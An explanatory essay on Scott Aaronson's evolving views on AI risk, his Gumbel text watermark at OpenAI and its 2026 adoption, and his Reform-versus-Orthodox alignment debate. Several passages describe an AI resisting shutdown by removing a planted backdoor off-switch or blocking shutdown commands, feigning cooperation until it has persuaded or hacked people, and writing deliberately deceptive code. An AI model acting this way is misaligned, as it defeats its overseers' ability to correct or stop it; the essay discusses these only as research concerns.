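# Scott Aaronson on AI risk: from early doubts through safety work at OpenAI to his views in 2026

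## Aaronson's early doubts about AI risk and his move to OpenAI, 2008 to 2022

Scott Aaronson (born 1981) is an American theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Quantum Information Center. He works in computational complexity theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and most of his research concerns how quantum computers would change the answer. The best-known open question in the field, P versus NP, is whether a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem can always quickly find one too. Since 2005 Aaronson has also written a blog, Shtetl-Optimized, which records his opinions about advanced AI almost year by year. For over a decade he thought such AI was too distant and too poorly understood to spend his working time on. He then worked on AI safety from 2022 to 2024 at OpenAI, the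 company that makes the GPT language models. In September 2026 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom he had argued about AI risk since the 2000s, had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

### The argument he was answering

Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2008. He and his colleagues developed much of the early case that AI could end in catastrophe. The case starts from self-improvement. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a machine that could do it as well as its makers could build a better version of itself, which could then do the same. The Singularity is the period that would follow, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms the world faster than people can follow. Even people who took the idea seriously disagreed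 about how fast the improvement would be. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a scenario they called "foom".

A very intelligent machine need not be humane. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and more intelligence gives a machine no reason to replace its goals with kinder ones. Yudkowsky's stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an enormously intelligent machine whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips.

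Gaining power also helps achieve almost any goal. The paperclip machine will make more paperclips if it has more computers, money and iron, and fewer if somebody switches it off or rewrites its goal. It therefore has reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering, even if it bears them no malice. If all this is right, people must set the machine's goals correctly before it outgrows their control, and they get one try. Getting AI systems to do what people want, and not what they don't, is called the problem of AI alignment. Yudkowsky urged people to drop everything else and work on it.

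### "The Singularity Is Far"

Aaronson's first long piece on the subject, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson shared the wish to be rid of disease and death, and wrote that if witty and original machines made humans obsolete he would salute them, but he did not share Kurzweil's optimism. Kurzweil plotted transistor density, brain-scan resolution, the cost of DNA sequencing and much else on logarithmic scales, found exponential growth nearly everywhere, and expected it to continue until it met physical limits. Aaronson conceded that Kurzweil knew every such curve must flatten in the end, but disagreed with his view of history as steady progress with occasional setbacks. Aaronson saw a few fragile victories that malice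 and stupidity could still undo, this time for the whole planet at once. He also thought that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed already, which is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's extrapolation but hardly a forecast in itself. He admitted that temperament coloured his own view as much as it did Kurzweil's.

He then gave five reasons for not spending his life on the Singularity. The one he thought most important came from complexity theory, his own field. Complexity theorists do not spend their days on P versus NP, because they cannot yet answer far easier questions that probably have to come first. He thought a scientist asked how to build a human-level AI should likewise look for an easier underlying question and decline to say how far off such an AI is. He also argued that distant goals often turn out to be the wrong goals. Nearly every prediction about the 21st century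 from before 1950 now looks quaint, so the lack of a known objection to uploading brains counts for less the more distant the technology is. Finally, he appealed to comparative advantage. Some smart people already worried about the Singularity, just as some should worry about asteroids, which left everyone else freer to do other things.

The Doomsday Argument, his fourth reason, treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity had billions of years ahead of it, we would be improbably early. If civilizations tend to grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets, most people who ever live will live close to the end, and our position is ordinary. Aaronson took from this only "a certain check on futurian optimism". The argument counts against the paradise Kurzweil predicted, but if anything it supports Yudkowsky's prediction of catastrophe.

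Finally, Aaronson cited his own brief experience of AI research. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed robots to pass a ball, and at Berkeley he started in machine learning before switching to quantum computing. He came away with the impression that the field was lively but had an enormous distance to go. He wrote that, if "forced at gunpoint to guess", he would expect human-level AI to take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with obvious potential for surprises along the way.

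Aaronson also doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only faster or slower. He expected the same to hold for minds, so that a person could follow a superhuman AI by replaying it in extreme slow motion. Four years later he restated this as a conjecture that for every possible AI there is some factor *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI if it ran *k* times slower. He allowed that *k* might be something like 10^20. With a slowdown that large, being able to understand the AI in principle would be of little use in an emergency.

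Meanwhile, the world had wars, poverty, a warming climate and despotic governments to deal with. Aaronson thought it reasonable to first spread the 18th-century Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that had missed it, and only then transcend the human condition.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson had confused his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away. This was a good objection because it used Aaronson's own premise. If nobody can tell how far away AI is, Aaronson couldn't know that it was centuries away.

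In *Aaronson on Singularity*, a reply on his own blog, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) agreed that hand-coded AI was hard and far off, that people would be able to understand AIs, and that Kurzweil's predictions went too far. But he expected machine intelligence to come from emulating whole human brains in software, probably within half a century or so. People might well prefer to finish the Enlightenment first, he argued, but that preference would not affect when the technology arrived. He thought the prospect deserved more attention than global warming. He also thought that further study could reduce the ignorance Aaronson complained of, and that so few good academics attempted it mainly because the subject sounded silly to them. Hanson wrote that it would be of great value if Aaronson could help to change that. Capable AI has not come from brain emulation, but the point about silliness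 came up again later.

### Timing, mechanism and research

Aaronson and Yudkowsky recorded a video dialogue in 2009, mostly about the Singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. By viewers' accounts, they disagreed about when and how human-level AI would arrive. Aaronson thought in terms of a thousand years or more. Yudkowsky pictured a handful of people solving the problem in a basement, and Aaronson objected that science does not progress that way. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologized in case the two had agreed too much. In the comments, he granted that anyone who believed that the Singularity was near, and that action now had a fighting chance of steering it in predictable ways, would be quite sensible to be obsessed with it, as Yudkowsky was. But he did not think those beliefs were anywhere near as settled as evolution.

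The conditional helps separate three doubts that Aaronson's 2008 post had combined. He doubted that advanced AI would come soon. He also doubted parts of the story about how it would come and what it would be like, and he doubted that anyone could do useful research on the danger yet. Some of these doubts were stronger than others, and they did not all fade at the same time.

Aaronson conceded early on much of the argument about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2012 a reader asked him whether an AI without empathy would turn into a psychopath. He replied in *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic* that human categories such as "psychopath" would not fit an AI, which might pursue its goals in ways unlike those of any person, and that a paperclip maximizer would likely doom humanity. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers objected that a truly intelligent machine would ask itself why it cared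 so much about paperclips, Aaronson defended what amounts to the orthogonality thesis. He compared the machine's reward for each paperclip to an orgasm, and noted that plenty of brilliant humans have failed to reason themselves out of pursuing orgasms. He also saw no mathematical barrier to self-improvement, since even simple programs can rewrite themselves and simulate programs more complicated than they are.

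In the same letter, he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether AI has a single "key". Aaronson thought it did not, and that nobody would find one soon in any case. Yudkowsky had used the word in his 2008 comment, and Aaronson took him to mean that a few deep insights would unlock general intelligence (one reader objected that Yudkowsky meant the whole set of insights required, however many). Aaronson thought the evidence favoured statistical methods that rely on huge amounts of data and processing power at least as much as on "eureka" moments. This judgment about method aged very well. It also fit poorly with his guess of centuries or millennia, though he does not seem to have noticed at the time. If much of the progress comes from data and computing power, it need not wait for a long succession of great discoveries.

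Aaronson softened his view on timing over the years. In a 2016 interview for Scientific American, *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him whether he believed in the Singularity. Aaronson did not repeat his earlier guess. He said that his friends' timescales had always struck him as aggressive, that he had no alternative he trusted more, and that the uncertainty was too large for anyone's estimate to guide action. Yudkowsky had told him something close to this in 2008 but drew the opposite practical conclusion. Aaronson said that global warming, water shortages and "nuclear-armed theocrats" would probably need handling first, and that the Singularity was not among the top ten things that kept him awake.

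Aaronson's deepest doubt was about whether research could help. In the 2012 comments he had called the uncertainties so staggering that nobody could say whether research done today would raise the chance of catastrophe, lower it or make no difference. He told Horgan that it might backfire, since a researcher could uncover the secrets of AI too early or lull the world into a false sense of security. He compared the position to Pascal's Wager, where the gambler may be praying to the wrong god. He also argued that people master things by trying, failing and trying again, whereas the Singularity was supposed to allow only one attempt. He granted that if humanity had to get something right within ten years, it would have no choice but to try anyway, so this doubt depended partly on his doubt about timing.

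Aaronson was not put off by the people working on AI risk or by their mathematics. In October 2013 he hosted Yudkowsky at MIT for a talk that drew over 200 people, and in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* he called the talk "basically excellent". Yudkowsky discussed programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. He also discussed how a program could prove that an equally powerful successor would do nothing bad, a problem that runs into Gödel's theorem on the limits of proof. Aaronson enjoyed all this but remained sceptical. In an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data to make progress, because scientists need something outside their own heads that can show when they are wrong. He thought AI alignment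 had had neither for decades.

### GPT-3 and the move to OpenAI

On 17 June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking leave to work on AI safety. Two of OpenAI's systems had changed his mind: GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. He had not predicted that anything so impressive would exist by 2022. Neither system was a human-level AI, but both were good enough that worrying about one now seemed to him "more like prudence than like science fiction". They weakened his doubt about safety research even more, because people could at last test ideas on working systems and see them fail. Paul Christiano, a former undergraduate student of his at MIT, had also brought ideas from complexity theory into alignment, including a scheme in which AIs debate each other so that a weaker judge can check their claims. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, had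 just published a list of reasons to think humanity was almost certainly doomed. Aaronson thought he and Yudkowsky had swapped positions on whether safety research was worth doing.

He set out more of his reasoning ten days later, in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker that had grown out of an email exchange about whether ever larger language models would match human thought. In Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker argued that "general intelligence" is a meaningless notion. Intelligence is the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, somebody has to build the goal in from outside, and so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected no superintelligence, only better gadgets. (The premise that goals come from outside is very near the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky's side used to reach the opposite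 conclusion.)

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity some days later. If there were also sped-up copies of other great minds, humans would soon have little to do except understand and carry out the results. If a brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle, so whether anyone can build a superintelligence is now an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

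Pinker answered that a thousandfold speed-up would be negligible in a search through exponentially many theories, and that experiments would still run at the pace of the physical world. Aaronson thought the point about search failed because the hypothetical machine already had Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts before it was sped up. The point about experiments is stronger. It limits how fast such a machine could remake science, but it does not show that the idea of superintelligence is empty, which is what Pinker had set out to prove. Aaronson compared his state of mind to the early pandemic. In February 2020 serious people explained why the alarming extrapolation had to be wrong, and in March they asked why nobody had prepared. On AI, he was trying to keep his position "around February 26, 2020".

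Aaronson's job at OpenAI began with an exchange on his blog. Two commenters, Max Ra and Matt Putz, asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody might actually answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson decided he was after long conversations with Leike and others. He would take one year away from the university, work mostly from home in Texas, and keep 30% of his time for the quantum center and his students. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement but would go on blogging his general thoughts about safety. OpenAI wanted him to study the theoretical foundations of alignment, particularly whether computational complexity could help explain, in a principled way, how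 people can make an AI follow their wishes and avoid what they would object to.

Aaronson did not know the answer, but he suggested a few research directions. One was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where one wrong query can kill the learner. Another was what it means to explain a neural network's output, and how hard such an explanation is to compute. A third was how a weaker agent can check the behaviour of a stronger one, a question related to P versus NP. His best-known project at OpenAI, a watermark for AI-written text, was not on the list. He stayed for two years instead of the planned one, and left in 2024.

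Readers of AI safety forums mostly welcomed the news. Several expected his example to matter more than his theorems, since other academics and their students might find the subject easier to take up once a well-known complexity theorist had done so. Some were uneasy about his working for OpenAI. One feared that he would give the company unwarranted confidence in its own models, and another thought he would do more good by taking the year off to work independently and sharing whatever he found. Aaronson replied to critics on 18 June. He wrote that he could not prove OpenAI wanted more than his name, and that people would have to judge by his work. He admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable. He argued that the best time to join a fringe subject was when one could foresee it becoming mainstream, as he had done with quantum computing in the 1990s, because he could think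 of almost no research program that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He conceded that this argument might be self-serving. It also depends on other people doing the early work while the subject still sounds silly, which Hanson had asked him to help with in 2008.

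## The text watermark Aaronson devised at OpenAI, and its adoption by 2026

Aaronson spent his first months at OpenAI looking for a safety problem that a complexity theorist could do something about. He found one in the summer of 2022, partly because trolls on his blog were convincingly impersonating other people. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave that November, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Aaronson (2022) observed that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement. Students would hand in its essays as their own, propagandists would fill comment sections with its text, and a malicious person could imitate someone's style to incriminate them. A reliable way to recognize GPT's text would make all of these harder.

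Aaronson first considered simpler methods. OpenAI could store everything its models wrote and look up any suspicious text, but the results might leak what other users had been doing. A match would also prove little for text the model would give to anyone, such as a list of the first hundred primes. Another option was to train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose, but Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that he expected any given classifier to get worse as language models got better at predicting what people write.

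That prediction looks doubtful now. In his 2026 post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson wrote that he mainly sends worried colleagues to Pangram, a commercial classifier. A reader of the post quoted an explanation of why Pangram works: companies now train their models to prefer some kinds of answer over others, and those preferences make the prose detectable. GPT-3 had fewer of them, and its text was harder to detect. But a classifier's errors depend on how people happen to write, so it can't support nearly as firm a statement about false accusations as a watermark can. Another reader complained that Pangram had attributed large parts of his wife's children's book to AI.

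### Choosing tokens with a secret key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the company's server draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson did not change the model. He replaced the ordinary random numbers used in the draw with the output of a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This creates a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that anyone with the key can detect. Since he never had to look inside the neural network, he could prove theorems about the scheme, which suited his rule that research needs either data or a mathematical theory.

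The function takes the secret key, the preceding few tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The server then computes r^(1/p) for every candidate, where p is the model's probability for that candidate, and outputs the token with the largest result.

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the function gives them r values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Then r^(1/p) comes to 0.315, 0.475 and 0.0001, so the server outputs the second token, although the first was twice as probable. The third token, with a probability of only 0.1, would have needed an r above about 0.93 to beat the second.

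Over many steps with fresh values of r, these tokens would win 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, exactly as they would under ordinary sampling. To prove this, one can treat −ln(r)/p as each token's finishing time in a race, because the token with the largest r^(1/p) has the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the finishing time exceeds t is the chance that r is below e^(−pt), which is e^(−pt). Finishing times therefore follow an exponential distribution with rate p. The density for a token finishing at time t is p·e^(−t·p), and the probability that all its rivals are still running is e^(−(1−p)t), because their rates add up to 1 − p. Multiplying these gives p·e^(−t), and integrating that over all times from zero to infinity gives p, the token's chance of winning.

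Aaronson's scheme is equivalent to a procedure statisticians call the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the option with the largest total. Most later papers therefore call the scheme the Gumbel watermark.

He also had to decide how many tokens to feed into the function. If the function used only the candidate, the same words would always get high values, and a reader might notice that the model overused them. If it used a very long run of tokens, changing one word would spoil the r value of every token whose run included that word. In 2023 he was using runs of five, made up of the candidate and the four tokens before it. The watermark then survives if someone changes a few words or reorders some paragraphs, but more thorough rewriting weakens it and can remove it.

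### Detecting the mark

The detector needs the key and the text. For each token, it feeds the same short run of tokens into the function and recovers the r that token had when the server picked it. It can't recover p, because p depended on the whole conversation, including a prompt that a teacher checking an essay won't see. Aaronson says that working without p was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme solved. The rule favours tokens with high r whatever the prompt was, so the detector only has to check whether r is high more often than chance would explain.

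It does this by adding up ln(1/(1−r)) over the tokens. A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with r = 0.99 adds 4.6. Text from a person, or from a model with a different key, is unrelated to the function, so its r values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its score averages 1 per token. In watermarked text, a token that had probability p adds H(1/p) on average, where H(n) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, extended smoothly to fractions.

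For example, when two tokens are equally likely, the server picks the one with the larger r, and the larger of two such scores averages 1 + 1/2, or 1.5. With four equally likely tokens, the average is about 2.08. When a token's probability p is 1, the server picks it whatever its r, so the average is 1, as in unmarked text.

For a text made of 100 even two-way choices, the watermarked version scores 150 on average. An unmarked text of the same length averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. The total for unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, which gives it about a 6 in a million chance of reaching 150. A threshold of 150 would miss about half of the watermarked texts, since 150 is their average. With a threshold of 130, the detector would catch about 97% of them and wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 1,000.

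The watermark is much harder to detect in short texts. With 25 even choices, the averages are 37.5 and 25 and the standard deviation is 5, so the gap shrinks to two and a half standard deviations. Factual text is hard even when it is longer, because predictable tokens add almost no evidence. After "The ball rolls down the", for example, GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows as log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the number of tokens needed, while cutting the acceptable chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

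Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype in 2022 that could detect a reasonable signal in a few hundred tokens. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that Meta built on Aaronson's rule. In a test on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, its detectors raised no more false alarms than the theory allows. The detectors count each repeated run of tokens only once, since a recurring phrase would otherwise supply the same evidence twice.

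### Later theory

Aaronson's proof covers one token at a time and treats the r values as fresh random numbers. Once a company fixes its key, the rule involves no randomness, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. Sander and colleagues point out that when a run of tokens recurs within an answer, it produces the same r values again, which can trap the model in a loop. Meta's remedy is to alternate at random between two keys. A developer can also return to ordinary sampling whenever a run of tokens repeats.

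In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set out to design a watermark that nobody without the key could detect by any feasible computation, even after asking the model any number of questions. Their scheme samples normally until the answer contains enough randomness, then uses that stretch of text to seed later choices, so the seeds almost never repeat. Aaronson describes this as a substantial improvement on his scheme.

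*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) improves the detector. It keeps Aaronson's way of choosing tokens but replaces the logarithmic score with one that gives more weight to values of r very close to 1, up to a cap. This helps most with predictable text. Suppose that at every step the model gives one token probability 1 − β and another a small probability β. The number of tokens needed for detection then grows roughly as 1/β² in Aaronson's analysis and 1/β in Lattimore's, ignoring logarithms. Lattimore also proves that no scheme of the same general kind can do much better, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities at each step are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which isn't true of real prose.

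The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and several co-authors argued in 2023 that a determined adversary can remove any watermark without spoiling the text, provided the adversary can judge whether a text is still good and can make small random changes that usually keep it good. After enough changes, the text is effectively a random draw from all the good answers, so the watermark is gone. Aaronson calls the assumptions plausible, but two readers of his 2026 post disputed them. Alex Selby doubted that small changes can lead from one good text to every other, since some equally good versions may require a complete rewrite. A reader named DavidM added that the theorem lets the adversary's running time grow with the number of steps needed to mix the text thoroughly, which could be astronomically large. These objections seem right about the theorem, but they offer little reassurance in practice,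 because an adversary can erase a mark that depends on short runs of words without being able to reach every good text. Researchers are now trying to put the mark in the meaning of a passage instead, which Aaronson thinks will make it much harder to remove, although these methods come without guarantees.

### From prototype to legal duty

OpenAI never deployed Kirchner's prototype. By Aaronson's account, the company's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor without one. According to *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, The Verge's summary of an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report, the system had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked.

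Any company that watermarked its text first risked losing customers to the others, so Aaronson looked to legislators to require it of all of them at once. He had hoped California would do so, but its law covered only audio and visual material. He also did not publish the scheme himself. Others rediscovered some of the ideas while he was still working on a paper, and by the time he sat down to write it, researchers in the field seemed to have absorbed his method and moved on.

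Google went ahead without a law and built its own watermark, SynthID-Text, into Gemini. The method, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by keyed random functions. This avoids the fixed answers of Aaronson's rule and still leaves each token's probability unchanged on average. As The Decoder reported, Google released the code but tightly restricted who could check a text for the mark. That made it of little use to Aaronson's academic colleagues, who had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were cheating.

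Article 50 of the EU's AI Act changed matters by requiring providers to ensure that AI output, including text, is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. A more detailed code of practice calls for an imperceptible watermark but exempts text under 200 tokens, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

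Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and about 190 others signed the code in July. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text in *How Claude’s text watermark works*, which traces the whole family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Aaronson wrote, "Thanks, EU!" Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. It also warns that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, so even a perfect detector would not settle every accusation of cheating.

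OpenAI followed with its own method, called textGrain. The company announced its plans on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The watermark now covers ChatGPT's text in the EU, and business customers anywhere can switch it on for their own products. OpenAI says the system prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities that average out to the originals. If two words are equally likely, for instance, one version might favour the first by 80 to 20 and another might favour the second by the same margin. The key selects a version and the model makes a fresh random choice from it, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when OpenAI sets it to flag 1% of unmarked ones.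 When OpenAI compared the 24 official EU languages at the same 1% false-positive rate, detection ranged from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish. The company then strengthened the watermark in the languages where detection was weaker.

Aaronson understood in the summer that anyone would be able to check text for Claude's mark. As of early December, however, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes detection as a private preview for eligible organizations, including regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, with wider access planned. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved institutions that study the technology. A university may therefore get access to Anthropic's detector, but neither company offers a public one that a lecturer could use to check a suspicious essay.

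### The dispute over quality

John Gruber, who writes the widely read Apple blog Daring Fireball, attacked Anthropic's watermark in August as a perversion of writing. He argued that only his own needs should influence the text a model writes for him. In a second post he acknowledged the argument that a watermark changes only the source of the randomness. He hoped this was true but thought it highly unlikely, because he could not see how word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning.

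Aaronson, who had been answering this objection since 2022, called Gruber an ignoramus on the topic. He replied that there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil, only "a cloud of probabilities" from which the server was going to draw one text anyway. Anthropic compares the change to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no worse, but someone who knows pi could tell afterwards from the moves that its digits had been used. A user who wants the most probable word every time can set the model to choose it, which removes the randomness that this kind of watermark depends on.

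A reader pointed out that Gruber had relied on an article that mainly explained a different kind of watermark. In that kind, the system selects part of the vocabulary at each step and raises the probability of those words, which distorts the output and can make it worse. Gruber's worry is fair for such schemes, but it doesn't apply to Aaronson's or to SynthID-Text, where the average probability of each word stays the same.

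Gruber had also asked for examples, but blind tests are better evidence. Sander and colleagues had people compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages without knowing which answer had the watermark. The judges preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, with no preference in the other 4,737. Scores on coding tests fell by a point or two, often because the model had left out a routine line at the top of a program, but changing the random seed or the key made as much difference. Google's trial on live Gemini traffic found no significant change in users' ratings. All of these tests come from companies with an interest in defending their watermarks, but the results agree with a proof that anyone can check.

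### Other theory work at OpenAI

Aaronson's second project began with a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists, who showed how to plant a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in a simple neural network. A secret input makes the network do something bizarre, and even someone who can see every number inside it can't find the backdoor without solving a problem that theorists believe to be intractable. Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off switch that a powerful AI could not find and remove, though some people saw the result as bad news for safety. He told Filan that the AI could still train a replacement without the backdoor, although it would then have to align the replacement with its own goals, or it could block any shutdown command before acting on it. The result was also rigorous only for networks two layers deep. He called his older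 question about learners that one wrong query can kill "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game, but in 2022 he knew of no good bounds even on the chance of winning the game. OpenAI had recruited him partly in the hope that interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover, could show people how to check a stronger AI. He never quite managed to make this more than an analogy, because those theorems need a precise mathematical statement to verify and nobody had one for an AI being good to people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for such a statement in their weekly calls.

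## Why he took AI risk seriously but was not terrified, 2022 to 2023

Nearly halfway through his planned year at OpenAI, Aaronson began to explain on his blog why he was working on AI risk without sharing Yudkowsky's despair. *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022) starts with a common jibe that AI alignment is a religion, with prophets, scriptures, an apocalypse and a god who doesn't exist yet. Aaronson granted that there was some truth in this, but replied that technology arrives whether or not anyone believes in it. He argued that aeroplanes resemble the old dream of Icarus but actually exist, as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 did, and that somebody had to think about what far larger versions of those models would do in ten years.

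Aaronson also said that if alignment was a religion, it had grown large enough to have a Reform branch. Borrowing terms from Judaism, he called the view of Yudkowsky and MIRI "Orthodox AI alignment" and his own "Reform AI alignment". He took the risk seriously but expected warnings and partial failures before a catastrophe, and he favored working on problems that researchers could already test. He thought a large fraction of safety researchers in universities and companies shared this view.

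### Orthodox and Reform

Aaronson listed eight differences between the Orthodox and Reform views, half of them about the danger itself. The Orthodox fear an AI that pursues some strange goal and deceives people while it prepares to destroy them. Reform worriers accept that possibility but fear bad people using powerful AI at least as much, and expect that danger to come much earlier. The Orthodox picture a "foom" in which an AI goes from seeming harmless to plotting murder within hours or days. Aaronson pictured something more like climate change, which informed people see coming decades ahead but can't agree to prevent. The Orthodox also think a superintelligence could get whatever it needs by thinking, for instance by tricking a laboratory by email into building tiny self-copying robots. Aaronson thought it would need a steady power supply, reliable ways to act on the physical world and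 probably human allies. Finally, the Orthodox expect a few elite engineers to decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, while Aaronson saw AI as one danger connected to many others. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, could change which country gets the best chips.

The other four differences are about what to do. Aaronson thought winning broad public support for any AI policy was close to a moral duty, while the Orthodox expected little from public outreach. He wanted mainstream science to join the work, but they found its norms too slow. The Orthodox discussed a "pivotal act", such as using a safe AI to run worldwide surveillance so that nobody could build a dangerous one, but he feared such an act would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. They also had little interest in safety research on existing systems, which he thought was one of the only ways to find out which safety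 ideas worked.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI, answered Aaronson point by point in the comments. He thought Aaronson had been unfair about foom, pivotal acts, mainstream science and the power of pure intelligence. He wrote that even Yudkowsky often spoke of a six-month takeoff, and that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join them if it could move fast enough. He agreed that an AI needs electricity and factories, but argued that a clever one could get them by acting cooperative until it had persuaded or hacked enough people.

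They disagreed most sharply about how much time would pass between AI that could destroy the world with human help and AI that could do it alone. Kokotajlo guessed perhaps a year, with about a 5% chance that people would use AI to destroy the world in that year. Aaronson guessed decades. Much of the Reform programme depends on a long gap, because a single year would leave very little time to learn from failures.

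Another reader objected to the labels themselves, writing that many people who don't think humanity is doomed are still wary of public advocacy, so the list's two camps don't match the real groups. The reader also said the framing seemed to invite conflict. A commenter called Ilio then scored his own opinions and came out Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one, which supports the objection that the list sorts people poorly. The list is still a good guide to what Aaronson himself believed in 2022, though he told Kokotajlo that he had only suggested his leanings and had not yet argued that the Reform side was right.

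### Learning from weak systems

Aaronson's faith in research on existing systems came from his rule about data and mathematical theory. He told Filan that quantum computing had advanced for decades without interesting experiments because theorists knew exactly what a quantum computer would be. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had almost no theory to explain its success, but its researchers could try things and measure the results. String theorists lacked both, and made progress by working on small parts of their subject that they could define precisely. Aaronson wanted alignment researchers to do the same, and his watermark was one such part of alignment.

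He thought work on making language models safer was on the right path, but admitted that this didn't show how much remained to be done, just as progress on easier problems doesn't show how far away an answer to P versus NP is.

But lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Kokotajlo asked what anyone could learn from DALL-E's failures about aligning an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Another reader stated the Orthodox view more bluntly, saying that either the first general AI is fully aligned or everyone dies, so there is no room for trial and error. Aaronson replied to Kokotajlo with a list of recent lessons, including that a little extra training on top of a language model could suppress a surprising amount of misbehaviour, and that researchers who trained a model to lie could then look inside it and find something like its true beliefs. The second finding is relevant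 to deception, but those models had not chosen to deceive anyone and were not trying to defeat the people examining them.

Aaronson also conceded to Filan that if AI jumped straight from GPT to systems that plotted in secret and killed everyone with their first move, he would agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed. But he expected deception to develop gradually, like other abilities, so AIs would lie clumsily before they lied well. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently from other numbers, in a way an inspector wouldn't notice. GPT wrote a condition named "not five" that checked whether the number was five. Aaronson judged it about as good at deceit as a preschooler.

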